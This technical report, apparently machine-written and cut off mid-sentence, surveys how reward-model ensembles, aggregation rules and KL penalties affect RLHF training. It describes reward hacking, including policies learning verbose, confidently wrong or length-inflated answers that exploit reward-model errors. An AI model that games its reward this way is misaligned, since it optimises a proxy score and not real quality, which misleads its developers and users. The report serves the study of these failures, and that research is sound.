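# Ensembles of critique models and dynamic KL coefficients in RLHF training

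## What goes wrong in RLHF training?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of its responses are better. Developers use it for qualities that are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula, such as helpfulness, tone or how good a summary is. People cannot grade every response that training produces, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their judgements. The language model, known as the policy, then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Much of the trouble with RLHF arises because this reward is "at best a proxy objective", as Lambert (2025) puts it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

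Researchers have done a lot of work on two remedies for problems in RLHF training. One replaces the single reward model with an ensemble of critique models and combines their scores into one reward with a formula. The other uses a dynamic KL coefficient to raise or lower the weight of the KL penalty during training. This penalty is subtracted from the reward and grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as. Whether either remedy can fix a problem depends on where in the training procedure the problem arises.

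### From preference pairs to a reward

OpenAI's InstructGPT models are the usual reference case. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote demonstrations of good answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, which turned it into a model that follows instructions. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking gives pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, so nine responses yield 36 pairs, and the reward model learned from these pairs. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the SFT model, now called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scored higher.

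A reward model is itself a language model, with a final layer that outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. People supply only comparisons, so training needs a link between comparisons and numbers. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking from paired comparisons, provides one:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean that people are equally likely to prefer either response. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that they prefer the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all pairs. The loss is 0.13 for a pair that the model ranks correctly with a gap of 2, and 2.13 for a pair that it ranks wrongly by the same gap. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues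 could therefore shift the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. Anyone who combines several reward models also has to account for these constants, since each model may have a different zero point.

The resulting scores contain errors. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed only about 73% of the time, and that reward models predicted the preferences of contractors outside their training group with 69.6% accuracy. Some errors are systematic. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou et al., 2023) examines the test pairs on which the scores from its 7B reward models differed most from human preferences. On Chinese data, the reward model gave higher scores to longer responses that contained invented facts. In an English example, a user asks for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi dish, and the reward model scored a confident reply that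 wrongly calls it a porridge above one that asks for more information. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more likely, including replies like these.

### The objective and its optimum

A policy that trains on reward alone can move towards text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores mean little. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

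maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. The KL coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty.

Training subtracts the penalty from each response's reward. For example, a response might have a reward of 2.0 and a log-probability ratio of 12 nats, which means the policy is e^12, or about 163,000, times as likely to write it as the reference model is. With β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 × 12 = 0.6, which leaves a reward of 1.4. With β = 0.2, the penalty would be 2.4 and the reward would fall to −0.4, so training would favour a response with zero reward and no drift from the reference model.

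The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The proof takes one line. For any single prompt the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*), and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. It also follows that, at the optimum, every response to a prompt has the same penalised reward, β log Z(x).

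The optimal policy reweights responses that the reference model could already have written, and β determines how sharply. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. With β = 0.05, the optimal policy favours the higher-scoring one by e^2, about 7 to 1. If the rewards differ by 1, the odds become e^20, about 485 million to 1. A β of 0.05 therefore offers almost no protection at the optimum against a scoring error of one unit, though a run may well end long before it gets there. The right β depends partly on the scale of the rewards.

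### PPO, GRPO and the two kinds of critic

Nobody can compute π* directly for a language model, because Z(x) sums over every possible response. Policy-gradient algorithms instead move the model toward π* by sampling responses, scoring them, and raising the probability of tokens in responses that did better than expected while lowering the probability of the others. The advantage, A, is how much better a response or token did than expected, and algorithms differ in how they estimate that expectation.

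PPO (proximal policy optimisation) takes it from a value critic, a network that trains alongside the policy and predicts, from a partly written response, the reward still to come. The policy update then maximises the average over tokens of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where ρ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the sample. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage earns no further credit once its probability has risen by 20%. The clip restrains a single update. It sets no limit on total distance from the reference model, which thousands of small updates can still make very large, and that is the job of the KL penalty.

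GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) doesn't use a value critic. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and computes each advantage as the response's reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four responses with rewards of 1, 1, 3 and 3 receive advantages of −1, −1, 1 and 1, and so do four responses with rewards of 2.00, 2.00, 2.02 and 2.02. When the responses in a group are about equally good, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the noise in their rewards.

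The value critic is easy to confuse with a critique model, especially because both Ouyang and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues start the value critic from the reward model's weights. A critique model scores the policy's responses, and those scores define the goal of training. It can be a reward model or a language-model judge, which is a language model prompted to grade responses. The value critic only forecasts the score, which gives the algorithm a baseline to compare the actual score with. A poor value critic mostly makes the updates noisier or slower, whereas a poor critique model trains the policy toward the wrong goal. Even a perfect value critic would not correct that error, because it would forecast the same wrong scores.

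### Runs that collapse

When practitioners call RLHF unstable, they may mean that a run breaks down, or that training goes smoothly but teaches the model to give bad responses. A breakdown is visible on the training charts. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes PPO runs in which the policy suddenly began refusing prompts or stopping mid-sentence, while average response length and reward dropped. The runs did not recover, even with a KL penalty, and the experiments that varied its coefficient, β, tested no value below 0.05. *Ring-lite* (2025) reports a similar pattern with GRPO on distilled models, which had learned from a stronger model's outputs. Reward fell steeply after a few steps and never returned to its starting level, and models that had been through more epochs of supervised training collapsed sooner.

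Such failures often come with a loss of entropy, which measures how varied the policy's choices are. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this loss as a feedback loop. Reinforcement learning concentrates the policy on behaviours that worked, so it explores less and finds fewer new successes, and later updates reinforce an even narrower set of behaviours. In the GRPO runs of *Scaling Up RL* (2025), entropy dropped sharply early on without intervention and stayed low. A KL penalty with β = 0.0001 was among the measures that reduced the drop, and the final recipe kept a KL penalty partly to prevent runaway divergence from the reference model.

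It is less clear how much the loss of entropy matters. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) associates early entropy collapse with worse test results. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that the correlation depends heavily on the task, and that performance can keep improving without any loss of entropy. Researchers also disagree about the causes. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists explanations based on PPO's clipping, the model architecture and training dynamics, and adds its own. It also notes that KL and entropy terms can limit the reward or destabilise optimisation. Most of this evidence comes from training on reasoning problems with checkable answers. The feedback loop does not depend on the source of the reward, but it could be stronger or weaker with a learned reward model.

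Sudden growth in KL divergence is another warning sign. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats anything above 15 nats as an explosion and suggests cutting the learning rate tenfold or adding an adaptive KL penalty. No single threshold can suit every set-up, though. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) plots usable results out to 150 nats for 1.4B-parameter policies trained with PPO.

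Training sometimes crashes because of the reward model. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that prompts unlike the reward model's training data often led to instability or even collapse, because the scores misled the policy. It therefore drew prompts from the reward model's own dataset and used a 72B-parameter reward model. With this setup, it trained 8B and 14B policies with GRPO for around 800 steps with the KL coefficient β set to zero. A run can therefore be stable without a KL penalty, at least when the reward model is much larger than the policy and the prompts resemble the reward model's training data.

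### Runs that only look healthy

Over-optimisation means continuing to train after increases in the proxy reward, the score that training maximises, stop raising the gold reward, a better measure of quality that researchers use as a check. It may not be visible in the training loss or the proxy reward. When Zheng and colleagues trained a 7B policy with plain PPO, the loss converged and the reward climbed, but human evaluators and GPT-4 found no matching improvement in the responses. This was reward hacking, as the policy had settled on patterns that the reward model overrated. The KL divergence, response length and perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the responses are under the policy, were more informative than the loss and reward. The failed policies wrote longer and more predictable responses.

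Ensembles of reward models are a remedy for over-optimisation. A response that exploits an error in one model may score poorly with the others, so the combined reward can fall even as that model's score rises. An ensemble may also steady the reward signal, but it doesn't correct an excessive learning rate. The KL penalty affects both over-optimisation and training stability. Zheng and colleagues describe it as an entropy bonus that keeps the policy from narrowing too soon, and as a restraint that keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on. Researchers who vary β, the penalty's coefficient, during a run hope to get this protection when the policy needs it and avoid its drawbacks the rest of the time.

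### Measuring over-optimisation with a gold reward model

Human labels are too expensive for measuring quality at hundreds of points along a training run, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model, the 6B model from InstructGPT, in place of human labellers. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs. They then optimised policies, mostly of 1.2B parameters, against a proxy and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point.

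They optimised in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-n, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, with no training of the policy. The KL divergence of best-of-n has an exact formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting model, let u be a response's rank by score, from 0 to 1, among all the responses the model could give. A single draw has a uniform u, and the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n responses, which is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.4 nats for 10 draws, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. The divergence grows slowly because best-of-n only picks from responses the starting model writes.

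One prompt from the experiment, a riddle about what is full of holes yet holds water, shows roughly what kind of response scores well. The proxy in this example had only 12 million parameters.

| Draws (n) | Selected answer, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage on mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
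| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model rates the pothole above the sponge, a reminder that "gold" here means only a larger model than the proxy. Single prompts jump about like this. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score follows smooth curves, which Gao and colleagues express through d, the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

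R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. (The original calls them α and β, but this report uses β only for the KL coefficient.) The term with a describes the early gain, and the term with b describes the damage that later overtakes it. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b). For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, with a gain of 1, and returns to its starting level at 16 nats. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000, where its prediction held. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right very near the start.

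Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL is a poor measure for comparing how much different methods have optimized. The two methods look more alike when plotted against proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

Random error in the proxy is not enough to make the gold reward fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise, the expected gold gain is the proxy gain times Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, a proxy gain of 2 brings a gold gain of 1, so the proxy overstates the improvement but the gold reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the actual decline mainly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training pairs, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it has stopped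 helping. Averaging the scores of several judges can reduce noise, but whether it helps outside the training distribution depends on whether the judges make errors on different responses.

Larger reward models did better. For reinforcement learning, a could stay the same across all sizes while b shrank steadily as the reward model grew, so the early gain was similar but the gold reward started to fall later. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes over the same data gave no benefit, although four times as much fresh data did. Policy size made surprisingly little difference. A 6B-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2B one because it started with a higher reward, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues also used their curve to estimate the benefit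 of retraining the reward model on fresh labels along the way. If a and b stay constant and the distances from each round add up, k rounds should raise the gold reward at distance d by b·d·log k.

They found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one from a larger version of the experiment, with a 70B gold model, proxies of 0.6B to 4B parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best attainable gold reward grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this fits only slightly better than log M (R² of 0.992 against 0.990) but much better than the square root of M (0.803). In their theory the useful KL budget also grows with log M, so ten times as much data allows only about 2.3 more nats of drift. They selected or reweighted samples from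 a fixed 4B model, so the law has not yet been tested with actual policy training. Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs.

### Did the KL penalty help?

Gao and colleagues set the KL coefficient β to zero in most of their PPO runs. In one experiment they varied it, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2B parameters each. At a given KL divergence, runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy reward than runs without one, but the same gold reward. A larger β only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping the run early would.

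If that result is general, a KL controller can at best keep a run near the peak of the gold curve. Raising the curve would take a better reward signal, which a larger reward model provides and an ensemble might. However, Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO itself restrains each update, which was already slowing the drift in every run, and they could not explain why this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty. The result also covers only the gold reward at a given KL distance, not whether a penalty prevents crashes. Even if the penalty serves only as a form of early stopping, β has to be set without knowing where the peak is, because there is no gold curve outside a synthetic experiment.

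## How much error does averaging several judges remove?

Averaging the scores of several critique models, or judges, reduces the errors specific to each judge but not the errors they all share. Averaging two judges with unrelated errors can therefore remove more error than averaging dozens with similar ones.

### What goes into a score

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write the score that judge j gives to response y as

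r_j(x, y) = q(x, y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x, y)

Here q is the response's true quality, b_j is an offset that judge j adds to every response to prompt x, and e_j is an error that varies from response to response. This error has a part c that all judges share and a part u_j specific to judge j, so e_j = c + u_j. For example, a judge may score all answers about medicine too high (b_j), misread a table in one of them (u_j), and overrate long answers as every other judge does (c).

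Per-prompt offsets do little harm because they cannot change which response scores highest, and GRPO cancels them when it subtracts the group mean. Reward models are likely to have them because the Bradley–Terry loss does not fix a zero point for each prompt. An error shared by the judges is more serious because it can change which response scores highest.

The scores also need a common scale before averaging, or the judge with the widest range will dominate the average. Afrin and Shihab subtract a constant from each judge's scores and divide the result by another, fitting both constants on data reserved for that purpose.

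### The variance of the average

Suppose that J judges have errors with mean zero and variance σ², and that the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the summed errors contains J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, which average ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the mean error, ē:

Var(ē) = (Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²)/J² = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If the shared and individual parts are independent, this equals Var(c) + Var(u)/J, and ρ is the shared part's fraction of the total variance. Adding judges shrinks only the second term.

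Independent judges would have a mean error with variance σ²/J. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges that would do as well as the actual ensemble:

J_eff = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for samples in which neighbours give similar answers.

| Correlation ρ | 2 judges | 5 judges | 20 judges | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
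| 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 4.17 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.25 |

At ρ = 0.5 the formula simplifies to 2J/(J + 1), which is below 2 for any J. For example, 100 such judges are equivalent to 1.98 independent ones.

### How correlated are real judges?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another in 1,000 cases, and Kohli counted an answer as an error if it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones, and the first five alone were worth 1.96. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.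 When the panel was unanimous, it was right only 90.9% of the time.

Larger panels do little better. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.36 among 21 judge configurations that checked product data, which makes them worth about 2.6 judges. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that a panel of 32 had between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. But the number depends on the kind of error. When they compared the spread of the panel's votes with the spread of human labels, rather than marking each vote right or wrong, the same panel was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 human annotators.

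The formula also assumes that all the judges are equally accurate. On one of Kohli's datasets, the best single judge was right 84.2% of the time, but the panel's majority vote was right only 77.7% of the time because weaker judges with similar errors outvoted the best one. Less accurate judges can also improve a panel. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members with less accurate but less redundant ones, which made the panels more diverse and slightly more accurate.

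Two judges whose errors are only weakly correlated can still share many mistakes if each makes many. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, paired 15 open-weight models and used simple classifiers on their internal activations to judge whether claims were true. With one type of classifier, the error correlation was 0.36 for same-family pairs and 0.26 for different-family pairs, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share was slightly higher for different-family pairs.

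All these measurements come from fixed sets of items. RLHF produces new responses and favours those that score well, so the relevant correlation is the one on those responses, which could be higher or lower than the measured one.

### Why selection makes small errors matter

Best-of-n favours responses that the judges happen to overrate. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) points out that the winning score can rise with the number of candidates even when all candidates are equally good. With 64 equally good candidates and normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, the winner's error averages about 2.34, although the average error over all 64 is zero. Reinforcement learning has a similar bias because it raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected.

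Afrin and Shihab bound this effect for an ensemble that picks the best of K candidates by mean score. Leaving aside the average offset, the expected amount by which the ensemble overrates its choice is at most

√(2v · log K)

where v bounds the variance of the mean error. To see why, let z_k be the mean error on candidate k. The chosen response's error can't exceed the largest of the K errors, and for any λ > 0

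E[max z_k] ≤ (1/λ) · log Σ E[exp(λz_k)] ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2

The first step replaces the exponential of the largest error with the sum of all K exponentials, which is at least as large. The second step assumes that E[exp(λz_k)] is at most exp(λ²v/2), its value for a normal distribution with variance v. Choosing λ = √(2 · log K / v) minimizes the right-hand side and gives the bound.

The table shows this for K = 64 and σ = 1. Its last two columns give the actual averages, rather than the bound, when true quality is also normally distributed with variance 1 and independent of the errors. The average overrating is then 2.34 · v/√(1 + v), and the average quality of the chosen response is 2.34/√(1 + v).

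| Judges | v | Bound on overrating | Average overrating | Average quality of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 2.88 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| Five, ρ = 0.8 | 0.84 | 2.64 | 1.45 | 1.73 |
| Five, ρ = 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.23 | 1.11 | 1.85 |
| Unlimited, ρ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.04 | 0.96 | 1.91 |
| Five, ρ = 0 | 0.2 | 1.29 | 0.43 | 2.14 |

A perfect judge would pick a response with an average quality of 2.34. Five independent judges come fairly close, but even an unlimited number of judges with ρ = 0.5 would close only about a third of the gap between one judge and a perfect one. The ensemble also reduces overrating much more than it improves the quality of the chosen response, so a smaller gap between proxy and gold reward doesn't necessarily mean much better responses.

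The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 64 to 4,096 candidates multiplies it by √2, from 2.88 to 4.08 for one judge. Afrin and Shihab also show that, on average, the chosen response falls short of the best candidate by at most twice the bound. This second limit is very loose. In their simulations with normal errors, the actual shortfall never exceeded 12% of it.

### When the bound applies

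The bound requires scores on a common scale and errors that average zero over a fixed distribution of candidates. The errors must also be "sub-Gaussian", meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Errors on different candidates don't have to be independent. The tail condition determines v, which can exceed the ordinary variance, so using a measured variance for v may not give a valid bound.

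The requirement of a fixed distribution is hard to meet in RLHF, because every update changes which responses the policy writes. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if, given everything that came before, the errors still average zero and have the same tails. They warn that training can break this condition by moving the policy to responses on which the judges are no longer calibrated.

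The tails of the error distribution also affect how well best-of-n works. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analyse scores that equal a bounded true reward plus an independent error. As n grows, best-of-n keeps improving with normal errors, levels off with Laplace errors, which have somewhat heavier tails, and eventually does no better than a random pick with very heavy tails. Even normal errors can make best-of-n worse than random if they vary most on bad responses. On public data with 32 responses per prompt, they found that such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation. That is reassuring for small searches, but 32 responses are unlikely to include an error that affects one response in a thousand, and a long training run may well produce one.

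The winner can be checked by scoring it with a judge that took no part in choosing it. Shah and Li prove that this removes the bias if the new score is independent of the old ones. In a case they work out with correlated scores, the new score's expected error is Jρ/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) times the winner's mean error. For five judges with ρ = 0.5, this is 83%. If the five overrate a response by 1.11, a sixth judge of the same kind will overrate it by about 0.93 and appear to confirm their choice.

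### What disagreement can and cannot show

Nobody can observe the errors directly during training, but the judges' disagreement is easy to compute. Let D be the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. If all judges have the same offset on a prompt, its expected value is

E[D] = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

The shared error c moves every score and the mean by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the disagreement D. Aggregation rules that penalise disagreement therefore act only on errors the judges don't share. Differences between the judges' constant offsets add to D, so judges can disagree about every response's score and still rank the responses identically.

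The expected disagreement E[D] and the variance of the mean error Var(ē) always add up to σ². If σ were known, low disagreement would therefore mean that most of the judges' error survives averaging. In practice σ is unknown, so disagreement alone doesn't determine how much error remains. Five judges with σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.8 have an expected disagreement of 0.16, and so do five with σ² = 0.2 and ρ = 0. The variance of the mean error is 0.84 in the first case and 0.04 in the second, a 21-fold difference.

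A cleverer statistic would not help, because Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone do not determine the shared error. Take any function h(x, y) that averages zero over the responses to each prompt. Add h to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

(q + h) + b_j + (e_j − h) = q + b_j + e_j

The scores stay the same if a response's true quality and the judges' shared error change by equal and opposite amounts. Suppose three judges give response A scores of 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and response B scores of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.0. A may really be one point better, or the two may be equally good, with all three judges overrating A by half a point for its confident tone and underrating B by half a point. No analysis of these six scores can tell the two cases apart.

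Finding shared error therefore requires extra information, such as human labels, checkable answers or a known logical relation between items. Gorbett and colleagues use pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same claim with "larger". If two judges accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is true. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the test misses the error because their answers are consistent. When the judges gave their answers as text, the test detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. It has no obvious equivalent for qualities such as helpfulness or tone.

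Many studies use a stronger judge as the reference instead, but any error in the reference then looks like an error that all the other judges share. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the mean error had a true variance of 0.625, but a reference with noise of variance 1 raised the estimate to 1.626. Combining two references with independent errors brought the estimate back to 0.623. This may not work as well with real references. Two reward models they considered as references had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

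### Tests with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles drawn from five reward models, with up to 7B parameters, on responses from two small language models. They measured errors against a separate 8B reward model. An ensemble of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. When choosing among 32 responses, a single judge overrated its choice by 1.19 for one language model and 1.27 for the other, while the ensemble overrated its choice by 0.80 and 0.69. The shortfall from the best available response shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. Noise in the 8B model would lower the estimate of 1.5, so the true figure may be higher. The test also used only one set of four judges, so the improvement could partly reflect which judges were in it.

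A second test avoided both problems by using mathematics questions with known answers and trying every subset of the five judges. A 360M-parameter model wrote 32 answers to each question. Selecting answers by the plain mean of all five judges' scores gave a correct answer on 10% of the 120 test questions, compared with about 37% for a perfect judge. The full ensemble did 2.8 percentage points better than single judges (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and none of the other aggregation rules reliably beat the plain mean. Only 3% of the language model's answers were correct, so these results may not carry over to stronger models.

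The researchers also tried to use data to certify a limit on the error without assuming sub-Gaussian tails. With 80 pairs of responses, the limit was valid but useless, because it was no tighter than the range of the scores. They estimate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs.

### What a policy learns from a large ensemble

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for policies trained with a KL penalty. Suppose n reward models are drawn independently from some distribution, for example by repeating the same training procedure with different random seeds. As n grows, the expected gold reward of the policy that is optimal for the average of these n models approaches that of the policy that is optimal for the average over the whole distribution, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

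The proof has two steps. First, the difference between R_n and r̄ averages out like any other sampling noise, so its typical size falls as 1/√n. Second, a small change in the reward changes the optimal policy's gold reward at most proportionally.

As the ensemble grows, the policy converges to the right one if r̄, the reward averaged over all possible training runs, equals the gold reward. If every run inherits a bias from the training procedure, r̄ contains that bias, and adding reward models only brings the policy closer to the biased one. The reward models can be independent draws and still have correlated errors in the sense of the variance formula, because they all share the difference between r̄ and the gold reward.

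The KL coefficient β determines how much damage this does, as it does with a single reward model. If r̄ overrates by 0.5 one of two responses that are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, the optimal policy produces the overrated response about 22,000 times as often as the other at β = 0.05, but only 2.7 times as often at β = 0.5, even if r̄ averages infinitely many reward models.

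A small β also weakens the guarantee. If all rewards lie between −B and B, the constant in front of 1/√n can be as large as exp(2B/β)/β. For B = 1, this is about 7 at β = 1 and almost 5 billion at β = 0.1. These are worst-case values, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments with ensembles, so we can't tell from the theorem how many reward models a real training run needs.

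## How should the scores be combined?

Averaging is the simplest way to combine scores, but it lets a single judge's mistake raise the policy's reward. If one judge in five overrates a response by 5 points, the mean rises by 1 point, and training makes such responses more likely. Other rules reduce this effect but underrate some good responses.

### A worked example

Suppose five judges score three responses to the same prompt:

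- Response A: 2.0, 1.8, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1
- Response B: 5.0, 1.5, 1.6, 1.4, 1.5
- Response C: 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, −1.0

The judges agree on A. One judge scores B far higher than the others do, and one scores C far lower. In the table, m is the mean of a response's scores, D is their variance (the average squared distance from m), and λ sets the strength of the penalty for disagreement.

| Rule | A | B | C |
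|---|---|---|---|
| Mean: m | 2.00 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Median | 2.00 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| Minimum | 1.80 | 1.40 | −1.00 |
| Mean minus standard deviation: m − √D | 1.86 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Mean minus λ times the variance: m − λD, with λ = 0.5 | 1.99 | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| The same with λ = 0.1 | 1.998 | 2.004 | 1.944 |

B has the higher mean, 2.2 to A's 2.0. A scores higher under the median, the minimum, the standard deviation penalty and the variance penalty with λ = 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the variance penalty leaves B ahead by 0.006, and A overtakes it once λ exceeds about 0.103. When the scores are this close, the choice can depend on how the software computes the variance. Dividing the sum of squares by 4 instead of 5, the usual correction for small samples, raises B's variance from 1.96 to 2.46 and puts A ahead even at λ = 0.1.

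Coste and colleagues call the minimum "worst-case optimization" and the variance penalty "uncertainty-weighted optimization". Later papers don't always use these names the same way. For example, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses "uncertainty-weighted optimization" for a penalty on the standard deviation, so values of λ from different papers may not be comparable.

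### What each rule assumes

The mean works best when the judges' errors are unrelated and average zero. For five judges with unrelated, normally distributed errors of variance 1, the combined score has a variance of 0.20 under the mean, 0.29 under the median and 0.45 under the minimum. The median of five judges is as precise as the mean of about 3.5 judges, and the minimum is as precise as the mean of about 2.2. The median and minimum can beat the mean only if the errors don't meet these conditions.

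Taking the median relies on most of the judges being roughly right about a given response. Two of the five can be wrong by any amount, and the median will still lie within the range of the other three scores. However, it also discards a correct warning from a minority. If the fifth judge gave C a low score because it alone noticed an invented citation, C still receives a reward of 3.0.

Taking the minimum protects against overrating as long as at least one judge does not overrate the response. It has no coefficient to tune, but it lets any single judge reject a response. If the fifth judge was wrong about C, the minimum rejects the best of the three responses.

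Both penalties rely on judges disagreeing more about responses that the mean overrates. They treat unusually high and unusually low scores alike, so the fifth judge's low score reduces C's combined score both by lowering the mean and by raising the variance.

The rules also differ in what a policy gains by pushing up a single judge's score. Under the mean of J judges, each extra point from one judge always adds 1/J to the reward. Under the minimum it adds nothing unless that judge gave the lowest score. Under the variance penalty, the gain per point from judge j is

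(1/J) · (1 − 2λ(r_j − m))

This turns negative once the judge's score r_j exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2λ), which is 1 point at λ = 0.5 and 5 points at λ = 0.1. Beyond that, fooling the same judge further lowers the reward. The side effect is that a deserved increase in that judge's score also lowers the reward. If the first judge had a good reason to raise B's score from 5 to 6, B's reward at λ = 0.5 would still fall from 1.22 to 0.78.

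### A common zero and a common unit

All of this assumes that a score of 2 means the same thing from every judge. Bradley–Terry training does not guarantee this for reward models, because it allows each model's scores for a prompt to all be shifted by a constant specific to that model.

Adding a constant to all of one judge's scores doesn't change how the mean ranks responses to a prompt, but it can change the ranking under other rules. Suppose one judge scores responses P and Q at 1 and 2, and another scores them at 2 and 0. The minimum ranks P higher, by 1 to 0. If we add 10 to both of the second judge's scores, they become 12 and 10. The minimum then ranks Q higher, by 2 to 1, because the second judge never gives the lowest score and so has no influence. The variance penalty with λ = 0.1 also switches from P to Q, while the mean ranks P higher by half a point in both cases.

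Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fix the constant by adding a term to the loss for each pair:

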